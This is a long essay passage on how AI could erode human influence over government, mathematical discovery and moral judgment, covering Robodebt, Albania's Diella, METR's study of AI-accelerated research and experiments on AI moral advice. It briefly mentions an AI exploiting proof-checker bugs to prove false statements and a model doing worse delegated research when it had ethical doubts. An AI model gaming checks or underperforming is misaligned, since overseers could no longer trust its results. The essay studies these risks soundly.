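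Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services, and those people can refuse orders. Ordinary officials have a milder form of this power because they apply rules with discretion. A benefits clerk who sees that an applicant has misread a question can phone her instead of rejecting the claim.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from the mid-2010s until 2019, gives an idea of what can happen when a government stops having staff check individual cases. It used a simple calculation, not advanced AI. Staff had previously looked into mismatches between tax records and the income that people on benefits had reported. The automated scheme instead spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so it demanded money from many people with irregular earnings who owed nothing. A clerk looking at a person's payslips could have seen the mistake. Software can also be designed to allow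 for irregular earnings, but then its designers make that decision for every claimant at once.

"Rentier" states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on their citizens, are a partial test of what happens when a government needs people less. Kulveit and colleagues say that citizens who pay no taxes engage less in politics, while the government can use its wealth to keep elites and the army loyal. They expect something similar in a state that lives on taxes from AI companies.

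The evidence about oil is mixed. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Many oil states were autocracies before they earned money from oil. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one.

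The comparison with oil states could therefore be too pessimistic for countries that start with working courts and elections. But it also understates the risk in one way, because oil states still need people to guard their rulers and run the ministries, and a state with sufficiently capable AI might not.

The Gulf states also complicate the idea that being needed gives people influence. Foreigners do most of the work there and have no vote, while citizens, whose labour matters much less to the economy, receive generous benefits. People's work seems to protect them mainly when they can organise or withhold it.

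### Good decisions that nobody can explain

Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that citizens could also lose something even in a state that served them well, if they couldn't understand how it reached its decisions. "Algocracy" is his word for government organised around computer algorithms.

Public decisions bind people whether or not they agree, so the way a government makes them has to be legitimate. Danaher thinks this requires that the people affected be able to take part in the procedure and understand its basis, however good the results are. An algorithm might produce better results than any committee but be too complex for people to participate in or understand its decisions. Relying on it would then make the government more effective but less legitimate.

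He models the argument on the philosopher David Estlund's case against "epistocracy", or rule by those who know most. Even if some people do know best, others can reasonably ask why that entitles them to rule, especially if outsiders can't tell who the experts are.

A government might deny a prisoner parole because an AI system predicts that he will reoffend. The system may well be right more often than judges are. But if nobody can tell him which facts counted against him, he can't show that one of them is false, and he doesn't know what to change before he applies again.

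Danaher considers two responses and is pessimistic about both. One is to resist by keeping algorithms out of such decisions. This means giving up whatever they do better than people, which could include preventing deaths. The other is to accommodate algorithms, for example by having people review their results or by improving people's ability to follow them. He doubts that people could keep up with increasingly complex systems.

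Danaher's problem is most serious where no group of people can follow the reasoning behind a decision and challenge it in public. Human decisions can be opaque too. Few voters can follow how a central bank sets interest rates, yet most accept its right to do so, and judges may give reasons that differ from their real motives. But a central banker can at least explain the decision to other economists, who can criticize it publicly.

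Since 2016, language models have become able to explain the prediction to the prisoner in plain words. The explanation helps him only if it describes what actually produced the prediction, and a fluent explanation may not do so.

### Deliberation as a cost

Governments might also give up deliberation because it seems to take too many resources. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this could happen once a state relies on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task. "Policy myopia" is the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slow, hidden problems.

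The March 2026 paper starts with AI systems that select information for how well it holds attention. They push emergencies, which need quick answers, to the top of the agenda. A three-month inquiry looks like a bottleneck next to a system that answers in seconds, so agencies cut it. Analysts who used to study long-term risks move to emergency work or leave. Eventually, so few people can still question the systems' advice that no agency is willing to pay to rebuild their expertise. The systems keep pursuing the values people gave them at the start, even if the public's moral views have since changed. Elections still take place, but representatives ratify what the systems recommend.

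In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. With safeguards such as formal ways to contest decisions, this takes 25 to 35 years. The figures depend on the equations and settings Sahoo chose, and no data from real agencies support them, so they are not a forecast.

The first step of the argument is the weakest, since a government could just as well use AI to watch the falling water table that ministers overlook. The claim about cost is more convincing, because saving staff time is one of the main reasons to automate an office. Even so, governments have long kept slow procedures such as juries, public inquiries and repeated readings of bills, because law and custom protect them and people think them fair. Sahoo's argument is a reason to worry most about deliberation without that protection, such as the two days a planning officer spends talking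 to neighbours.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albanian prime minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a member of the cabinet. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported that Diella would oversee all public procurement, meaning the state's purchases from companies, and that Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption".

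More than a year later, most of this is still a plan. Diella began as a chatbot in January 2025. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that, as of August 2026, the government had not fully set out how it would oversee tenders. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told the German broadcaster DW that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker.

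On 17 November 2026, Rama said the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system. According to the speech, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Diella would assemble a file on each company from more than 40 public registers. It would also supervise the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the assessment of bids. The agency's summary adds that humans will still make the decisions. A second assistant, "Gjoni", is due to join Diella soon, according to Kokonozi (2026) in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. The economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement by "autumn of next year", presumably 2027, according to the agency's undated announcement, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*.

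Albania has given an AI system a minister's title, but officials still award public contracts. The tasks planned for the system could still give it a lot of influence. If a specification requires a feature that only one company's product has, that requirement decides who wins before anyone submits a bid.

The people who run a government AI system could change its settings, or the data it relies on, for personal gain. IntelliNews reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks. The agency's director and deputy director face charges, though nobody had been indicted by August, and Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders.

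### Drafting laws in the UAE

The UAE plans to use AI at an earlier stage of government, the writing of laws. Maryam Al Hammadi, the secretary-general of the cabinet, described the plan in a November 2026 speech covered in Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). The system will connect laws with court rulings, public services and public opinion, look for gaps, and propose drafts for specialists to review. It will also track how laws work in practice. The government is still developing the system and hopes to make it available in 2027.

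The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) reported on 8 December that a new federal decree-law requires human review of AI-generated decisions and recommendations and bars AI systems from taking over the authorities' decision-making powers. Officials will therefore keep formal authority over each law, while AI helps to set the agenda and write the options.

The government also wants to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%, which could put pressure on the review. As an invented example, suppose a law now takes 100 days, 50 for drafting and 50 for review and debate, and the government wants to cut this to 30. Even if AI drafted the law instantly, officials would have only 30 days for review and debate instead of 50. An efficiency target can therefore shorten deliberation without anyone deciding that there was too much of it.

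Al Hammadi also discussed an AI agent that would process a trade licence application and itself decide whether to issue the licence. She said applicants must be able to find out who is responsible and to object to a wrong or biased decision. The government wants a 50% shift towards such self-executing AI in its work within two years, Al Bayan reports.

### Politicians and their chatbots

Individual politicians have delegated smaller tasks to AI. In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often asked chatbots for a second opinion, with questions such as what other countries had done and whether his government should do the opposite. He used them for part of the search for options but still made the decisions himself. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on, according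 to records that *New Scientist* obtained in 2025.

In 2023, Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, had ChatGPT write a local law to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously, and he revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. Rosário chose the goal and the councillors voted, so humans made the political decision. But his colleagues didn't know about ChatGPT's role, so they couldn't take it into account.

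These cases became public through interviews, a records request and a confession, so they can't show how common the practice is. None of these politicians gave up formal authority, and a chatbot may give them more choices by pointing out an option their staff had missed.

### What governments could gain

Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect that a state run largely by AI could have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. An AI system has no relatives to favor with contracts, but it also doesn't challenge its government out of personal conviction. Both differences come from removing officials' discretion, which they can use to demand a bribe or to refuse an unjust order. Automating a corrupt licensing office may therefore be a clear improvement, while automating the riot police would remove a protection against unjust orders.

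Evidence that AI has already reduced corruption in Albania is weak. Alfapress' repost of a January 2026 *New York Times* article reports that outside analysts credited Diella with more impartial procurement decisions. That is hard to reconcile with the government's statement in November that it was still preparing the system. Rama's strongest figure is that contracts negotiated directly, without a public notice, fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. Little of that drop is due to AI, since most of the period came before Diella existed. The figure also doesn't account for tenders that were formally open but rigged.

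AI might also let more people take part in public decisions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested an AI system with groups in Britain that discussed divisive political questions. The system turned the members' opinions into a statement the group might endorse. People generally preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. A government could use such a tool to hear from thousands of residents instead of the thirty who come to a meeting. The residents would need some way to check the result, though, because the same system would summarise the evidence and write the group's statement.

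Finally, a system's reasons can be easier to test than an official's. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that investigators can change one fact about an applicant and run an algorithm again, which they can't do with a person. If the answer changes when only the applicant's surname does, the surname affected the decision, which an interview with a clerk would not reliably reveal. This weakens Danaher's objection where outsiders have access to the system, but not where the supplier keeps it secret.

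### Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

Albania and the UAE both rely on people to check what AI proposes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require this kind of oversight and concluded from earlier research that people are mostly unable to provide it. Green warns that requiring human review can make a poor system look safe and shift the blame for its errors onto the reviewer.

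In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-protection hotline use a computer-generated risk score when they decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. In a field study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff didn't know about the fault, so they must have noticed that some scores didn't fit the cases.

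Experiments in the Netherlands also count against the idea that officials simply obey computers. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, gave people identical advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants, who included civil servants in one experiment, did not follow the algorithm more. This doesn't prove that they used good judgment, since people can also defer too much to experts.

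Human review makes a system's decisions more accurate only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose a system decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer corrects half of those, but also wrongly overturns 3% of the 980 correct decisions, which is about 29. The office ends up with about 39 wrong decisions instead of 20. If she overturned only 0.5% of the correct ones, there would be about 15 wrong decisions, fewer than without her review.

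The hotline staff had information about the family that didn't come from the score, so they could notice when the two disagreed. Many reviewers have no such independent information. The minister with three flood plans knows about the valley mainly from a summary by the system that chose the plans. To catch its mistakes, she would need someone who had read the 3,000 letters.

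## What changes when AI makes the discoveries?

A minister who distrusts a summary can send someone to read the 3,000 letters behind it, but the reasons behind a scientific discovery can be much harder to read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, got the company's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers. The proof has 17.4 million lines of code, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Reading one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day, a person would need more than 16 years to finish it.

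People had still chosen the question, and they can be confident of the answer because software checked every line. Discovery involves choosing a question, finding an answer, checking it, understanding why it is true, and deciding what to do with it. People could lose any one of these tasks to AI and keep the others.

### Who did what in 2026

Four mathematical results from 2026 show different divisions of labour.

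In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows barely faster than *n*. In May, an OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements where the number of such pairs grows at least as fast as *n*^(1+δ), where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI (2026) says it had given the model a collection of Erdős's problems as a test, and that outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

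Some mathematical rules turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian conjecture is, roughly, that if such a rule can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere. In July, Alpöge announced a counterexample, a rule in three variables that sends three different points to the same place. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that Alpöge's announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the example.

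In October and November, OpenAI's systems proved that multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^(9/4) arithmetic operations and no fewer. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that human researchers have since found their own proofs of the October result, that 9/4 is achievable. The November proof that no faster method exists is 111 pages long and relies on companion papers that OpenAI released the same day.

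In December, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of a conjecture that Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made in 1984. In some number systems, a number can be factored into primes in more than one way, and mathematicians use class groups to measure how far a system is from having unique factorisation. The proof shows that a certain part of these groups has an average size of exactly 2. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that a team of AI agents called Cogentic made the discovery under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) that he was the only human collaborator.

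| Result | Who chose the question | Who found the answer | Who checked it | Who understands it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | People | AI | People | People |
| Jacobian conjecture | People | AI, prompted by people | People and software | People, except for one step |
| Matrix multiplication | People | AI | Software, and people for the October half | People, at least for the October half |
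| Cohen–Lenstra case | People | AI, guided by a person | Software | Too early to say |

The software in the table includes Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Cogentic wrote the Lean version of its own proof, but a person still has to make sure that the Lean statement means the same as the one in the paper. Johan Commelin, who directs a project that maintains a library of Lean proofs, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that this takes human experts. He added that some of OpenAI's Lean proofs seemed to cover less than the papers did. For example, the Lean statement about matrix multiplication leaves out algorithms that use division. This makes little difference to the exponent, but somebody had to notice it. The statement is short even when the proof is enormous, so people can check it without reading millions of lines.

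The fifth task, deciding what to do with a result, went mostly to the companies. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers with 377 results at once. An advisory group that included distinguished mathematicians had recommended the release, but many others objected. The Association for Human Mathematics, which has over 800 members, called for a boycott of OpenAI and described the release as "a demonstration of power". These mathematicians had lost influence over their field to the people who owned the AI.

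### Understanding takes longer than checking

A short calculation is enough to check the Jacobian counterexample, but the formula doesn't show why it works. More than a thousand terms have to cancel, which *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on Terence Tao's blog *What's new*, compares to a massive miracle. Tao explains most of this cancellation with school algebra. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to write it as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one, depending on which factor is kept separate. The counterexample comes from this multiplication, so three different starting points lead to the same product.

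Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some calculations, and he still has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for one step. But he can now explain the idea to other people, who can ask whether it works for other polynomials. The formula alone would have shown them only that the conjecture was false. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who held that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

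AI's proofs may be getting harder to understand. In May, Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that the unit distance proof used known tools in a new place. In October, OpenAI's release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems, computers cannot efficiently find even slightly better approximate solutions than standard methods do. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found its central construction "alien" and needed another AI model to piece together claims scattered across the paper. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of its proofs had yet been understood by any human.

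On 27 October, less than four weeks after OpenAI's preprint, Amir Shpilka (2026) published an explanation of the faster algorithm, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. For the Riemann hypothesis, Aaronson expects an explanation to take years.

People could keep learning and still fall steadily behind. Suppose AI systems produced 60 important mathematical results a month and people managed to understand 20. After two years, people would know far more mathematics than before, but they would understand only 480 of the 1,440 new results, and many of the later results would build on ones they hadn't understood. AI could help by explaining its results. People could also choose which third to understand, although it is hard to choose well without knowing what the rest contains.

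### When nobody understands the reasons

Scientists already rely on results they cannot check. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discusses a physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. None could have done all the work alone, and some wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number. Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe something without having the evidence, if one has good reason to think someone else has it. People who insisted on checking everything themselves would end up with fewer and worse beliefs.

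In Hardwig's account, people always have the evidence, even if it is spread across 99 of them. If nobody understands an AI's proof, people have to trust the proof checker Lean instead. For example, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen presumes that a proof building on his own work is correct because there is supposedly a Lean version, and says he will need time to digest it.

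This kind of trust can be well founded. According to Aaronson, no AI result with a Lean proof had needed a retraction by 20 November, while several without one had. People also built Lean and can inspect it. Aaronson wants them to fix its remaining bugs urgently, since a sufficiently motivated AI could use them to prove a false statement. But a proof that nobody understands gives people excellent reasons to believe a theorem without showing them why it is true. They would struggle to say which assumptions matter most, or what would happen if one changed.

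Fields outside mathematics have no equivalent of Lean. A clinical trial can show that a drug works even if nobody knows how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out its main mechanism. But a two-year trial can't reveal a harm that takes twenty years to appear, and a researcher who understood the mechanism might know where to look for it. Sometimes nobody can run a good test before acting. If an AI system concluded that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere would cool the planet without weakening the monsoon, people would have to understand its reasoning, trust its conclusion without understanding it, or give up the plan.

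### How findings shape what people want

People can't pursue a goal they have never thought of, and discoveries often suggest new ones. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which gave people a reason to ban the gases that hardly anyone could have had before. Manufacturers disputed the finding, other scientists tested it, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production. People could argue about whether to adopt the new goal because many scientists could follow the reasoning behind it.

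Now suppose an AI system had made this discovery by an argument that no chemist could follow, and had proposed three remedies. Governments could still choose one, but they couldn't tell whether the system had missed a fourth. They also couldn't tell how far to trust its estimate of the danger, which they would need to know to decide how much to sacrifice. They would be like the daughter who chose her father's care from a list she hadn't written, except that they would have no one like a friend or doctor to suggest what was missing.

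An AI system that directs research could shape people's later choices without misleading anyone. If it spent a city's entire research budget on asthma drugs, the city would later have several drugs to choose from and no new ideas for cleaner air. Human researchers and their funders have the same kind of influence today, but they disagree with one another, and outsiders can learn enough to challenge them.

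Such outsiders might protect everyone else. Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that people cannot govern a world of thinking machines if everyone defers blindly to the output. Braverman therefore wants people with mathematical training throughout government, industry and daily life, even if machines do the technical work. Citizens could then rely on human experts much as they do now, provided the experts could follow the reasoning.

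### AI's share of AI research

Research on AI itself is especially important because its results determine what the next systems can do and how well people understand them. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It reviewed internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November.

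Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the speed-up.

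The 80% is AI's share of the speed-up, not of all the research. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1. Without that contribution the pace would be 1.2, so about 40% of current progress depends on it. When METR included other developers' models in its analysis, the new pace was only 1.4 times the old one, and the same calculation gives about 23%.

We can't tell from either figure who chose the research questions. A researcher whose AI runs fifty experiments a day may have designed all fifty or approved a list the AI wrote. In the same month, OpenAI reported that a model's ethical doubts were associated with worse work on some delegated research.

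Outsiders can't examine most of METR's best evidence because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. They have to rely on METR as Hardwig's physicists relied on one another, though secrecy rather than difficulty prevents them from checking the evidence themselves. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and left even its own staff and Anthropic's researchers, who had seen it, very uncertain.

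### Would the end of human discovery be a loss in itself?

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman considers an argument that people would lose something irreplaceable if AI made every discovery, even if they got all the benefits. Worthwhile discoveries are scarce, and nobody can be the first to discover something that has already been discovered. If making discoveries is valuable in its own right, people would lose all of that value if machines made every discovery.

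Lederman grew up thinking of discoveries as among the great prizes of life, and part of him would like the argument to succeed, but he rejects it because of an imaginary case. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin and saved many lives. If we learned that an alien had discovered it thousands of years earlier, we wouldn't think Fleming's life had gone any worse. Lederman concludes that discoveries matter for what they bring about, such as the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself, or the end of a disease.

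Lederman's alien example shows convincingly that being first matters little. It is less convincing about whether making the discovery yourself matters, because Fleming still found penicillin himself. Relying on AI would be more like Fleming copying the recipe from the alien's notebook. He would have saved just as many people, but many of us would say he had achieved less. Someone who agrees can accept everything Lederman says about the alien and still see the end of human discovery as a loss.

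Leaving discovery to AI wouldn't have to be a loss overall. Lederman asks what could be more narcissistic than lamenting the end of other people's suffering because it takes away one's chance to be a hero. He still expects to grieve, and he compares his grief to what people feel about the dying dialects of Val Camonica, the Italian valley where his in-laws live. The dialects have their own words for every stage of preparing chestnuts, but even the old people don't want to go back to the years when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

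Lederman thinks some understanding would still be good in itself even if a machine reached it first. People would also still need to weigh arguments and make up their own minds, even if machines found all the new arguments. That seems more important for authorship of values than who makes the discovery. But Lederman also shares the fear that people couldn't understand a superintelligence's work, in which case they couldn't weigh its arguments. His essay deliberately considers the best case, and in the comments he says the distribution of AI's gains, and the political organisation it might require, are more important.

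### Better answers and human questions

Discoveries also give people more to choose from. A woman with an incurable illness can make few plans, and a cure might give her forty more years in which to change her career or her politics. She would gain those years even if neither she nor her doctor understood how an AI found the cure, just as most patients who took penicillin couldn't have explained how it worked. If people slowed research down only so that humans would keep finding the answers, some of them would die of diseases that AI could have cured. It makes more sense to protect people's role in the other tasks, especially choosing the questions, understanding the answers and deciding how to use them.

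In its announcement of the unit distance result, OpenAI says people will continue to choose the problems that matter. The company has an interest in saying so, but all four results fit the claim. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) also observed in late November that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

Braverman argues that people can keep this role however capable AI becomes, because a machine may suggest excellent questions but can't decide what matters to us. Mathematicians should therefore feel free to change what they reward. If someone learned to make gold, its price would collapse, and nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating. A proof may likewise lose value once machines can produce it easily.

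Braverman is right that human interests don't depend on winning a contest with machines, but people still have to know enough to form an interest. The questions behind the four results were decades old, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* notes that Erdős alone left thousands. But new questions often come from understanding the last answer. After reading the unit distance proof, the mathematician Thomas Bloom expected number theorists to look for other geometry problems that the same ideas might solve, which they can do because people understood the proof. If people understood a shrinking share of new results, they would increasingly have to choose among questions that AI had suggested.

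Bloom also runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, where many of the early AI results appeared. In October, he announced changes meant to draw more attention to why the answers are true, so that people would stop treating the problems as a scoreboard.

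## Should people let AI settle moral questions?

Software can check a proof that no mathematician understands, but no tool can check whether the daughter was right to give her working life more weight than her father's wish to stay at home. People ask AI such questions anyway, and a few users in the chat logs trust only the chatbot's ethical guidance. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should settle a moral question by taking someone else's word for it. Some writers argue that people should eventually hand most high-stakes moral decisions to AI.

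### Does AI advice change moral judgments?

In three experiments, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, presented online participants in the UK with everyday conflicts between self-interest and the interests of others. In one scenario, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the seller should do on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic.

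In the first experiment, 189 people read six such dilemmas, each followed by four sentences of advice. Some people got only selfish advice and others only altruistic advice. The AI model GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than people who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but the advice attributed to the philosopher was not significantly more persuasive.

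The two may still have differed in persuasiveness. The published figures imply a standard error of about 5.5 points for the difference, so the true difference could be as large as 13 points in one direction or 9 in the other. The experiment shows that AI advice influences people, but it was too small to measure precisely how AI compares with a human.

In the second experiment, 490 people answered a dilemma, chatted with a system called AdviceAI, and then answered the same dilemma again after reading its advice. The researchers had instructed the system to be useless to half of them. One participant asked what to do about teammates who don't pull their weight, and AdviceAI suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. People rated this version far lower, yet its later advice on the dilemma was about as persuasive as the other version's. Selfish advice from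 either version moved answers about 18 points towards selfishness, and altruistic advice moved them 6 to 11 points towards altruism.

These shifts are probably larger than they would be for moral questions in general. Landes and colleagues used only the laptop dilemma and one about a used car, chosen partly because AI advice had shifted people's answers to both in the first experiment.

In the third experiment, with 663 people, AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option but varied its reasons. It gave some people good reasons, others no reasons, and a third group absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if they sold for only $200.

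| What came with the selfish recommendation | Average change in people's answers |
|---|---|
| Good reasons | about 10 points more selfish |
| No reasons | 7 points more selfish |
| Absurd reasons | 7 points more altruistic |

The difference between good reasons and none was not statistically significant. (The paper reports a combined shift of 8.4 points for those two groups, which implies about 10 for good reasons.)

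Landes and colleagues wanted to know whether the reasons convinced people or whether people simply deferred to the advice. Good reasons added little or nothing, so they conclude that people mostly deferred after quickly checking that the advice wasn't obviously silly, an attitude they describe as "this advice seems good enough".

Their conclusion may be too strong. The main reason to sell the laptop online is an extra $100, which is obvious from the dilemma itself. A recommendation without a justification might have influenced people by making the selfish option feel more respectable, so that they gave more weight to a reason they already had, which isn't quite deference. Krügel and colleagues independently found that a justification made no difference in a dilemma about sacrificing someone, but the main consideration was probably obvious there too. A better test would use a dilemma whose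 best argument most people would miss.

Most participants said AdviceAI had not affected their answers, so asking people whether they rely on AI for moral judgments may reveal little. The experiments measured where people put a slider a few minutes later. The results don't show how long the change lasts or whether anyone would really break a promise to an uncle.

### Why taking someone's word seems odd in morality

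Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions. Someone who wonders whether to eat a steak types in the question and adopts the answer. Few people object to using an app to find a restaurant, but many feel something is wrong with forming moral beliefs this way, even if the app is always right.

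The philosopher Sarah McGrath turned this feeling into a puzzle for moral realists, who think that moral questions have answers that don't depend on what anyone believes. If such facts exist and some are hard to discover, some people should be better at discovering them, and taking their word should be no stranger than taking a geographer's. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* proposes that moral deference seems strange because we suspect that the supposed expert is no better placed to judge than we are. On that explanation, much of the strangeness should disappear if an AI system were clearly better at moral judgment than we are.

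It might be hard to find out whether an AI gives good moral advice. To check its track record, we'd have to know which of its past verdicts were right, and if we could tell that, we might not need its advice. Howell thinks this is less of a problem than it seems, because we could test an adviser on questions we judge well and then trust it on others, or rely on other people's word that it is good, as we already do with scientists.

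Alison Hills has a different explanation, which is that someone else's word can give us moral knowledge but not moral understanding. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Testimony* (2014) gives the example of a woman who believes that eating meat is wrong because a colleague told her so. Even if her belief is true, we'd expect her to be able to say why. Without the reasons, she might not know what to think about eggs or lab-grown meat. Hills's *Moral Testimony* (2013) also discusses whether trusting such testimony damages a person's character.

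The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) replies that this makes relying on testimony less than ideal, but not necessarily bad. A person who ignores reliable advice knows less and gains no understanding by ignoring it. She could instead accept the advice now and work out the reasons later.

How odd deference seems also depends on what people defer about. If the daughter asks how often people with her father's illness fall at home, she defers about a fact, and Howell sees little wrong with that. She might instead tell the AI system how much her father's wishes and her job matter to her and ask it to weigh them. The verdict would still rest on her own values, but Howell finds this somewhat troubling, especially if she doesn't know which of her values the system used. The most troubling case would be if she asked what she ought to care about and adopted the answer, because she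 would then receive her values ready-made instead of being their author.

David Enoch defends deference in *Moral Deference*. He argues that we have a duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, and that this duty sometimes requires us to follow a moral expert. To see the force of this, suppose a doctor has to decide whether to tell a dying patient a painful truth. In cases like this, she judges correctly 70% of the time and a colleague does so 90% of the time. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the colleague is right with a probability of

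(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 79%.

If the doctor followed her own judgment anyway, she would accept a 79% chance of wronging the patient in order to make the decision herself, and the patient might reasonably object.

Enoch thinks deference still feels wrong because moral emotions respond to particular things, such as a person's pain, rather than to wrongness in general. Someone who keeps a promise to his uncle only because an app said he should wants to do the right thing, but he may not care much about his uncle. Not caring could make him a worse nephew, but it wouldn't make his decision a mistake.

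### Moral deskilling and advisers that ask questions

Deferring to AI once might not harm the doctor, but a habit of deferring could. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that people learn to notice what matters morally in a situation through practice, and that they may lose this skill if machines do it for them. She calls this moral deskilling. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) explains why Vallor considers it worse than forgetting how to read a map. Map reading is useful only for getting somewhere, but moral skill is part of good character and valuable in itself, so getting better at something else, such as cooking, wouldn't make up for the loss of moral skill.

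A person with poor moral skills might still behave well while using an AI adviser. If she lost access to it, she would be no better at moral judgment than before, and perhaps worse. This is a prediction based on evidence about other skills. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai cite research linking reliance on satellite navigation to a poorer sense of direction, but they have no measurements of moral skill.

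They think an AI adviser could avoid the problem by asking questions, as Socrates did, instead of giving verdicts. Similarly, if it is raining, Rahij can point to the window and let Sonja see for herself instead of telling her. The adviser might ask the daughter what her father would miss most, or how she'd feel in five years about either choice. She would judge the answers herself, so it would matter less whether the AI system was sincere or even reliable. Professional players of the board game Go have improved by studying how AI plays, and perhaps people could learn from its moral reasoning in a similar way.

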